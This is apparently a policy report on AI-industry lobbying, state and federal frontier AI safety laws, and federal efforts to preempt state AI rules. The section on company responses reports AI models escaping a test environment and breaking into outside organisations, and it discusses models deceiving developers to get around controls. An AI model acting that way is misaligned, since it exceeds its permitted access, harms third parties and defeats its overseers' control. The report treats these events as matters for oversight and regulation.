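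The same companies report spending much less in Sacramento. Piedmont Exedra reports that Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying California officials in 2025, far more than in any other year since it started there in 2010. Google spent more than $3.5 million, according to Route Fifty (2026).

| Company | Federal, 2025 | Federal, January–September 2026 | California, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $19.0 million | At least $4.6 million |
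| Alphabet (Google in California) | $16.62 million | $9.43 million to June | Over $3.5 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $5.64 million | Over $200,000 |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $3.75 million | Over $155,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $1.44 million to June | No total available | No total available |

Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) is the source for the $5.3 million second-quarter amount included in Alphabet's 2026 figure. Axios reports $3.57 million for that quarter, apparently because it counts only Google and not Alphabet's other subsidiaries. Comparable company totals for Albany are not available.

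Meta spent nearly six times as much on lobbying in Washington as in Sacramento. That was about $49,000 for each of the 535 members of Congress and $38,000 for each of California's 120 legislators. These averages are rough, since lobbyists also visit governors and agencies, but they suggest that lobbying costs less in Sacramento mainly because there are fewer people to persuade.

Meta reportedly spent $518,000 in Sacramento in one period of 2025. That figure is easy to misread, because it is only 11 per cent of the year's $4.6 million and less than half of an average quarter. Spending was probably uneven across the year. Technology companies together spent at least $2.5 million there in the first six months, according to Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*. If that count is nearly complete, Meta and Google spent most of their combined $8.1 million in the second half,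 when the legislature held its final votes of the year.

Lobbying was also the smaller part of the industry's political spending in California. Big technology companies spent $39 million on the state's politics in 2025, and more than $25 million of that went to political committees (CalMatters, 2026).

### What a filing leaves out

Lobbying reports list the bills and subjects a company lobbied on, but they do not divide the spending among them. Meta's federal filings for the second quarter of 2026, for example, cover children's online safety, privacy and energy as well as AI. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a subject does not show which side the company took, and that the amount spent is not evidence that it got what it wanted.

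POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million, but the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Different methods would make the three companies' figures hard to compare with each other but wouldn't change their sum, so the gap remains unexplained.

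Anthropic, which publicly favours stricter rules, has outspent OpenAI on federal lobbying in every quarter of 2026 so far, so Brendan Steinhauser overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Safety advocates do still compete with many other lobbyists. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, so a group spending $1 million a year would account for less than 1 per cent of that total.

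### SB 1047 and SB 53 in California

SB 1047, Scott Wiener's first attempt at an AI safety law, passed both chambers in the summer of 2024, and Newsom vetoed it in September. CalMatters reported that companies, unions and other groups spent a record of nearly $168 million on lobbying in California that quarter, and that AI regulation was one of the main subjects.

Google alone spent $10.7 million, more than Meta spent in Washington in any quarter of 2025 or 2026 so far. But Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) links that spending to a different bill, AB 886, which would have made platforms pay news outlets. Google therefore spent at most $10.7 million against SB 1047, and the true figure may have been a small fraction of that. Still, state lobbying can become expensive when a bill threatens a company's revenue. Google spent about three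 times as much in those three months as in all of 2025.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same senator. Meta and Google outspent Anthropic in Sacramento by about 40 to 1 that year across all issues, but the bill, which Anthropic had endorsed, still became law. OpenAI reported spending little more than $155,000 in the state, yet Politico found that it had substantial input into the text. A few well-informed lobbyists may be enough for a company to influence a bill's wording, especially when the sponsor has already had one bill vetoed and wants the next one signed.

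The industry had a clearer success on data centres. Wu calls the defeat of bills to regulate data centres' energy use one of the industry's biggest wins of 2025. The bills would have set some of the country's first requirements to report how much electricity and water data centres use, though most had little to do with the safety of AI models.

### The RAISE Act's second negotiation

Neyman wrote that technology companies' lobbyists in New York were spending heavily to defeat the RAISE Act, with an implied threat to fund campaigns against legislators who helped it. He thought this would ordinarily have killed the bill despite its wide support, and he credited its survival to Bores's standing with legislative leaders. Neyman was raising money for Bores at the time, so he had reason to make the fight sound hard.

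The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, but Hochul did not sign it until December, so for six months the industry could focus its lobbying on her. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their spending in the state on bills like this one.

Campaign money added to the pressure. Leading the Future opened its campaign against Bores while the bill was still on Hochul's desk (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An affiliated group, Build American AI, announced $10 million of advertising for a single federal rule that would override state laws. Neither campaign was formally lobbying, but both showed the governor how the industry might treat politicians who supported the bill.

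Hochul signed only after lawmakers agreed to pass the changes she wanted, which brought the law close to California's. Nobody can say how much the lobbyists contributed to those changes. Hochul worried about the state's AI economy, according to OpenAI's Lehane, and she may have wanted a weaker law even without the lobbying.

### A letter that failed in Connecticut

Much less is recorded about spending on Connecticut's SB 5 in 2026, and no total is available for either side's lobbying. The trade group CCIA's known opposition consisted of testimony and a letter warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but Governor Ned Lamont still signed the bill.

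Testimony and a letter take little beyond staff time, so their failure is weak evidence about what a larger campaign would have done. A trade group also has to spread its work thinly across many bills. Broadband Breakfast cites a CCIA count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. At that rate, nearly nine in ten bills fail, many without anyone spending much to stop them.

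### What one person can undo

A governor changed the outcome in two of these four fights after majorities in both chambers had voted for the bill. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote of each chamber, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, but it has not overridden a governor in more than forty years. A donor could therefore help elect a friendly majority in Sacramento and still lose to a veto.

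An invented example shows why this favours opponents. Suppose a bill needs the support of five people: a committee chair and a leader in each chamber, plus the governor. If each is 80 per cent likely to agree, the bill's chance of becoming law is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. Opponents who cut the governor's likelihood to 40 per cent halve the bill's chance, to 16 per cent. Supporters who make the governor certain to sign raise the bill's chance only to 41 per cent, because it can still fail at the other four steps.

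The industry has also done better in Washington with one official, the president, than with Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, in a year when Meta spent more on federal lobbying than ever before. Five months later President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

A donor who wants a state bill to become law should probably start trying to win over the governor before the legislature passes it, while the sponsor can still trade away less important provisions. That work loses some of its value when a new governor takes office, as one will in California in January 2027. But a veto doesn't necessarily waste all the money spent on a bill. Neyman says the veto of SB 1047 led Bores to make AI safety his first priority, so some of the money its supporters spent in California may have helped produce a law in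 New York.

### Reaching Commerce, the FTC and CAISI

Federal agencies can seriously affect an AI company without a new law. Axios reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, and that the company's models went offline while it tried to negotiate. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying that quarter, which covered meetings with officials at Commerce, the Treasury and the White House, as well as work in Congress on subjects such as defence procurement and health care.

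Infobae reports that OpenAI's lobbyists contacted Commerce, the State Department and the White House in the third quarter. They discussed safety oversight frameworks and cybersecurity evaluations of OpenAI's most advanced models. Both topics are close to the work of CAISI, the federal testing centre. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a company can try to influence it through senior Commerce officials as well as by working with its technical staff.

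Public comments cost much less. PYMNTS describes AI regulation as moving "through committees, consultations and comment periods", and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was asking for feedback on its AI work. Anyone can comment, and an agency writing a formal rule has to consider significant comments. If it doesn't, a court may strike the rule down. A safety group with a good technical argument can therefore take part for a few weeks of an expert's pay, although a large company can afford to comment on everything.

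Nominating people to advisory committees is another inexpensive way to influence an agency. In the same month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of Commerce that houses CAISI, was looking for candidates for a national committee on AI. A nomination costs almost nothing, but having credible people to nominate is expensive.

Outside money has less influence over investigations. In 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas about safety incidents and privacy policies. Advocates can document a violation and submit a complaint, but officials decide whether to pursue it.

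### Paying for people

Donors can also help train people who will later work for Congress or an agency. Neyman guessed that each additional career in AI governance focused on catastrophic risk costs $500,000 to $1 million, a figure he called wild. He was thinking of fellowships, and assumed that a low two-digit percentage of fellows would enter the field because of the programme.

cost per added career = cost per fellow ÷ share of fellows whose careers the programme changes

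If 10 per cent of fellows enter these careers because of the fellowship, Neyman's range implies a cost of $50,000 to $100,000 per fellow. If only 5 per cent do, the same fellowships cost $1 million to $2 million per added career. Programmes can easily overestimate this share, because applicants already want such jobs and many would find them without help.

Meta spent an average of $295,000 in 2025 for each of its 89 federal lobbyists, so Neyman's price for a career would pay for one Meta lobbyist for about two to three years. Meta's lobbyists follow the company's instructions, but a donor cannot instruct an official whose fellowship they funded, and the official may come to disagree with them.

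Neyman first estimated that an expected seat in Congress costs $8.5 million, which would pay for about ten of these careers. He thought ten typical careers would probably do substantially less good than having Bores in the House, though perhaps by less than a factor of ten. Bores was an unusually promising candidate, and the comparison might be less favorable to an ordinary friendly member of Congress.

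Asking technical experts in the AI safety movement to fund Democratic candidates may also make it harder for them to join CAISI. Federal campaign donations are public, and Neyman believed the Trump administration was probably rejecting some job applicants who had given to Democrats. He advised people with a realistic chance of an important federal job not to give unless they already had a record of donating to Democrats.

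### Paying through the federal budget

Agencies need money from Congress to hire those experts. Neyman hoped that Bores, as one House member, might steer as much as $1 billion towards AI safety in a spending bill, but he estimated that electing Bores would, on average, add about $50 million a year for technical safety research.

Over a two-year term that would be $100 million, or nearly $12 for every dollar of his original $8.5 million price. At the $31 million his figures implied by April 2026, it would be about $3 per dollar. Both calculations depend on a supporter's guess about a first-term member of a 435-seat chamber, and there is no guarantee that any of the money would go to CAISI.

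Lobbying a member who already sits on the right committee could achieve the same thing without an election. Neyman ranked building relationships with sitting members of Congress among the next-best political uses of money after giving to Bores, which he thought was two to three times as good. But he made that comparison when the campaign launched, and by April improving Bores's chances cost more than three and a half times as much. If relationship-building had kept its value, it was the better choice by then, based on Neyman's own numbers.

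### What the next administration can reverse

The next administration can reverse a win at an agency, often without asking Congress. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Earlier that month, Biden's Commerce Department had issued a rule limiting exports of AI chips to most of the world. Trump's Commerce Department withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. In June the department turned the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had created, into CAISI and gave it a mission that put more emphasis on competitiveness.

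A donor who wins a favourable agency decision at the end of 2026 can count on it for at most a little over two years, until the next president takes office in January 2029. If that president has an even chance of keeping it for a four-year term, its expected life is about four years. It may be shorter, because an administration can also reverse its own decisions. The benefits of training staff may last longer, since civil servants often stay when presidents change, and those who leave can take their knowledge to a state government or a research group.

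Congress could protect CAISI by writing it into statute, as Obernolte has proposed. A later president could not then abolish it without Congress, although the agency's leaders could still change its priorities and Congress could cut its budget. Passing the statute would take 60 votes in the Senate, so a donor who wants the agency to last has to pay for much of the same work as one who wants a new federal law.

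## How much is a state AI law worth compared with a federal one?

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that make AI companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on the subject, would also have outside experts judge whether a company's plan is good enough, and it would let the government suspend a dangerous model. Those two additions account for much of the difference in value between a state law and a federal one.

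### What the laws require

California's SB 53 set the pattern. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

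The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

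New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording but gives companies less time to report an incident, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first such requirement in the country.

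California passed two laws on outside checks of AI in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI models. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, says developers can choose whether to use these organisations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the organisations "super-auditors" because they can judge whether a model does better than the legal minimum.

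The last column of the table lists the duties in the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027, safety plan and audit from 1 January 2028 | SB 813 from 1 January 2027 | Not law; safety plan and audit due a year after enactment |
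| Who has the heavier duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | Nobody; developers volunteer for assessment | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required | Not required | Required |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None | 72 hours |
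| Outside checks | Not required | Not required | Yearly compliance audit | Voluntary assessment | Yearly compliance audit; assessments at least every six months for the largest developers |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None for developers that do not volunteer | $1 million per violation per day |

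Under the federal bill, an auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own plan. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the plan was adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose because a company that expects enormous benefits could use it to justify a considerable risk.

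A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

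The federal bill also defines large companies differently. A lab with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would have the heavier federal duties but not the heavier state ones. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended this approach in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, saying it covers only the few companies that build the most powerful models.

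### Why one state's law can cover a model everywhere

A safety plan or an audit covers a model and the company that built it, wherever the customers live. A company can change what its chatbot shows to users in Illinois, but training a separate model for them would be very expensive. Once a company publishes its plan online, people in every state can read it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three laws reach any developer whose models are available in those states, which in practice means every major developer in the world.

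A company could avoid a state's law by withdrawing from the state, but would lose a lot of business. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, although they have only about 20 per cent of the population.

This broad reach makes the first state law much more valuable than later copies. A company that has written a safety plan for California can use nearly the same one in New York. New York mainly adds the 72-hour deadline and higher fines for repeat violations, and Illinois mainly adds the audit. Crowell & Moring advise companies to run a single compliance programme and plan for the strictest deadline, so the strictest state's rule on each point becomes the standard. A fourth state that only copied the others would add very little safety,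 though its law would be useful if a court struck down one of the earlier laws.

Some benefits stay within a state. Incident reports go to the states that require them, and California keeps its reports confidential. SB 53 allows state officials to share the reports with the federal government but does not require it.

### What companies have published and changed

The best evidence that companies respond to state laws with a single national policy comes from OpenAI. In May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of all three states, according to Crowell & Moring. But OpenAI also supported the bill and wanted matching state laws, so it had a strategic reason to show that such laws could work.

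According to SB 53's findings, the major AI developers already published safety plans voluntarily, though not all in enough detail. The act's main change was to let California's attorney general sue a large developer for breaking its own plan. That may encourage companies to promise less, since a vague plan is harder to break.

The law did not prevent serious failures in testing. In July 2026, six months after it took effect, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

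SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Amendments listed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection narrowed the bill by limiting some categories to incidents causing actual harm. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control.

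In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. The timing suggests that the attack, more than SB 53, prompted the request.

### A lawsuit that rests on general law

California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Those claims rest on general state law rather than AI-specific rules.

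Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Either remedy could affect the company far more than a $1 million fine. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

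If the court orders safer testing, people in every state will benefit. Supporters of SB 53 could not take much credit for that, because Bonta could have made these claims without it. The act may still help in such cases, since it makes companies publish commitments that an attorney general can compare with their conduct. Bonta's complaint calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive.

No fines under SB 53 are publicly known so far. It is also unclear how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will not start publishing anonymised summaries until 2027.

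### What later states and Congress have copied

The three state laws share "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Transformer describes SB 53 and the RAISE Act as de facto models for several other states.

Copying from other states has made some state AI laws weaker and others stronger. New York brought its RAISE Act closer to California's law because Governor Hochul thought the act's broad duties lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois also started from California's law but added an audit requirement.

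Audit requirements had already failed in two states before Illinois adopted them. California's vetoed SB 1047 originally included them, but SB 53 did not. New York lawmakers removed them from the original RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In February 2026 Wiener predicted that audits might return under California's next governor, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports. Illinois then made audits compulsory, and Newsom himself signed the voluntary version in September. Advocates who lose a provision in one state can therefore still win it in another.

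Congressional drafters appear to have borrowed from the states as well. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk follows SB 53's almost word for word. The bill's audit clause closely matches Illinois's, including the auditor's qualifications, the ban on financial ties and the 30-day deadline for publishing the results. Its sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, had released a longer draft in June. That draft also seemed to draw on the three states' laws, according to DLA Piper lawyers cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

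Advocates and company lawyers may have suggested the similar wording to both Congress and the states, so Congress might have written an equally strong bill without the states. But sponsors can more easily defend a duty that companies already have to meet in several states, and companies have less reason to fight it.

Text that a federal bill borrows from a state law has little value until Congress passes the bill. In September, the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing, which Obernolte hoped to get in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

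### Sponsors who reach Congress

Wiener and Rutinel, who won House seats in November, wrote what NDTV Profit describes as two of the most sweeping state AI laws. Both have negotiated AI rules with companies and a governor, and Wiener has said that SB 53 would make a good national standard. But as new members they will have little control over which bills come to a vote.

Their state laws were only part of the reason they were elected. Wiener was already a well-known state senator, and Nancy Pelosi's retirement had opened a seat in San Francisco. To use an invented figure, suppose writing an important AI law raises a legislator's chance of reaching the House by five percentage points. At Eric Neyman's launch-day price of $85,000 a point for Alex Bores, that would be worth about $425,000 in election spending. The effect could also be negative, as the industry's campaign against Bores suggests.

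### Small fines and little expertise

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which lawmakers cut from $10 million. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and a smaller share for a bigger company. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million.

State agencies also have little experience with advanced AI. Companies in California report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and those in Illinois will report to a similar agency. These agencies mostly prepare for disasters such as fires and floods. New York is creating a specialist office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by fees from large developers. The office may build expertise, but it will have to compete with AI companies for staff.

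The federal government has a head start because CAISI already tests models with several leading developers. The June draft would have given the centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Illinois plans to rely on outside auditors for much of the technical work. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, helped shape the bill but worries the audit will be too narrow. He told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its safety plan, pass its audit, and still release a risky model.

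No state can make up for a lack of federal action on chip exports or national security. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A dangerous military use of AI could therefore fall outside the law even if the developer is based in California.

### How copying can preserve a weak standard

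The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act all use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring cite a forecast that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But developers are learning to get more capability from each operation, so a future model could be dangerous but still fall below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

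As a partial remedy, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). The recommendations cover only the definitions of the models and developers subject to the law, and the legislature can ignore them. New York's new office has more power because it can add reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature.

California's narrow definition of an incident has already spread to New York and Illinois, which also count a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Companies can now satisfy several states with one set of procedures, so they have a reason to oppose a broader definition in any state. Congress could broaden the definition for the whole country, as the FRONTIER Act would, but it could also make the narrow one national.

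### Neyman's case for federal stakes

Neyman's case for electing Bores to Congress implies that most of what is at stake depends on federal decisions. Nearly all the benefits Neyman quantified were federal. He thought it worth electing Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, even though the state would lose him as a legislator.

The limits of state law support his view. But Bores was an attractive candidate for Congress largely because he had passed a state law, and donations aimed at federal policy may be poor value, despite the high stakes, if federal decisions are much harder to influence.

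Suppose, for illustration, that the FRONTIER Act's duties are worth 100 points: 20 for published plans and incident reports, 20 for compliance audits, and 60 for outside assessments and emergency orders. If SB 53 and SB 315 already provide the plans, reports, and audits, the federal law would add the other 60 points.

This comparison uses the same invented odds as the earlier one between the two levels. Spending $1 million raises a state law's chance of passing by five percentage points and the federal law's by half a point. The state law has a 60 per cent chance of surviving, and the federal law has a 90 per cent chance.

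expected gain from the federal law = 0.005 × 0.9 × 60 = 0.27 points

state law needed to match it = 0.27 ÷ (0.05 × 0.6) = 9 points

Another copy of SB 53 would probably be worth less than 9 points. A state law that required outside assessments could be worth much more, because it would provide some of the 60 points that no state has yet secured. But if Neyman is right about the stakes, a federal win on something like chip exports might be worth 300 points. With the same odds, a state law would need to be worth 45 points to be as good a target, which is more than SB 53 and SB 315 combined.

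## Can Washington erase a state AI law?

In the invented examples above, a state AI law has a 60 per cent chance of surviving, but the record so far is better. Between mid-2025 and early December 2026, the White House and members of Congress repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, and none of their attempts became federal law. Federal pressure still helped to stop or weaken several state measures, so a state can lose a law without preemption.

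### A ten-year ban that lost by 99 to 1

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on making or enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending bill. Hung (2026) identifies it as section 43201(c) of the original bill and uses Portland to show that it also threatened city ordinances. In July 2025 no governor had yet signed SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so the moratorium would have kept California and New York from enforcing them until 2035.

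The choice of bill mattered because a budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority. Supporters of the ban needed no Democratic votes, but they could not keep enough Republican ones. Senator Marsha Blackburn forced a vote on removing the ban, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the ban's defeat to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. The margin probably exaggerates senators' opposition, because even Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose.

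### The defence bill and the children's safety package

Trump tried again in November, asking House Republicans to put a ban on state AI rules into the annual defence bill "or pass a separate Bill", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the same day that his party was considering it. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, describes Republicans as once more seeking support for the language.

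Many lawmakers regard the defence bill as one that Congress has to pass, which makes it a good place to attach an unpopular provision. But it needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans would have needed Democrats to accept an idea that nearly every senator had just voted against. Public Citizen, a consumer group, demanded that Congress set minimum federal standards and leave state laws alone. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the attempt failed.

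Republican leaders and the White House next considered adding preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*. They hoped the package would attract votes from both parties. Child safety groups, among others, had opposed the earlier bans, so the plan would have made those groups choose between a law they wanted and the state laws they were defending. The plan had not become law by December 2026.

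### An executive order with no statute behind it

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and refer some of them to the task force.

States with such laws would lose access to "non-deployment" funds from a $42.5 billion federal programme for building broadband networks. This is money for purposes other than building the networks.

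The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but much of the rest stalled. Commerce missed its deadline, and National Law Review reported in May that the Commerce list was still incomplete. So were the policy statement the administration wanted from the FTC and the disclosure standard it wanted from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, had objected to the FCC's involvement, according to Broadband Breakfast.

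An executive order tells federal officials what to do. It can override a state law only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power, and no act of Congress does so for AI. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued this four days after Trump signed the order. He wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

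Federal agencies face the same limit. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency can preempt state law only when it acts within the power Congress has given it. Courts also don't have to accept an agency's opinion that a state law conflicts with federal law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim that its approval of drug labels blocked lawsuits under state law.

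The task force can sue under the Justice Department's existing power to ask a judge to strike down a state law that conflicts with an existing federal statute or violates the Constitution. One likely argument is that state AI laws burden commerce between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers raise pigs, even though most of the pork sold there comes from other states. A free speech challenge might do better against a law that controls what a model can output than against one that requires a safety plan.

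As of late November 2026, no court had decided whether the order or the FTC's theory can override a state AI law. The legal case against preemption by the president looks strong, but courts could still reject it.

### A blueprint and a proposed policy statement

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework. It asks Congress to "preempt state AI laws" that the administration considers too burdensome, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*. Under the framework, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalise a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its product.

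A statute along those lines would probably displace the main parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, because all three regulate companies that develop models. But the framework is a four-page set of recommendations. National Law Review points out that it preempts nothing, and companies still had to obey the state laws after its release.

On 1 July, the FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The proposal treats state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation. Courts recognise implied preemption, but the FTC mainly enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and Congress has not told it to create a national scheme for AI. EPIC replied that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

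A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, but judges can disagree. If the FTC adopts this one, which was still a proposal in late November, companies could cite it when they sue a state. It would be most useful against laws that affect the content of a model's answers, since the administration argues that such laws can force a model to alter "truthful outputs". It would be less useful against SB 53, because requiring a company to publish its safety plan is unlikely to force it to deceive anyone.

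### What the White House won without a court

Doug Fiefia's HB 286 in Utah shows how much the White House can do with a letter. The bill covered much the same companies as California's SB 53 and would have required similar safety plans and incident reports. It would also have required a child protection plan from large developers with popular chatbots that children could foreseeably use, and given employees who reported problems a right to sue.

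A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it. These accounts could both be true if he saw that the bill no longer had the votes.

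The letter had no legal force. It probably worked because a Republican White House was writing to a Republican leader who could influence the bill's future. A similar letter to the Democrats who run the California and New York legislatures might even help a bill's sponsor.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions such as hiring. The state replaced the act before any court ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. The new version relies mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC said it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

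Colorado might have weakened the original act even without the lawsuits, since Polis had misgivings when he signed it and the legislature had already delayed it once. Because the state changed the law before a ruling, the administration did not have to defend its legal theory. Seven weeks after Polis signed the replacement, the FTC was still using a law like the original act as its example.

Even earlier, the threat of losing broadband money influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills in their 2026 session, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Commerce had not yet named any onerous laws.

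Most states were harder to discourage. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 with a mandatory audit, a requirement that California and New York had both dropped. Federal pressure seems to work best on states whose leaders share the president's party or already doubt the bill.

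### The three-year freeze of June 2026

The most serious attempt at preemption came from members of both parties. According to LawAI, Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on an AI bill that would override state laws, and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts finally agreed. She wrote that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with exceptional cyberattack abilities, motivated her to support the bill.

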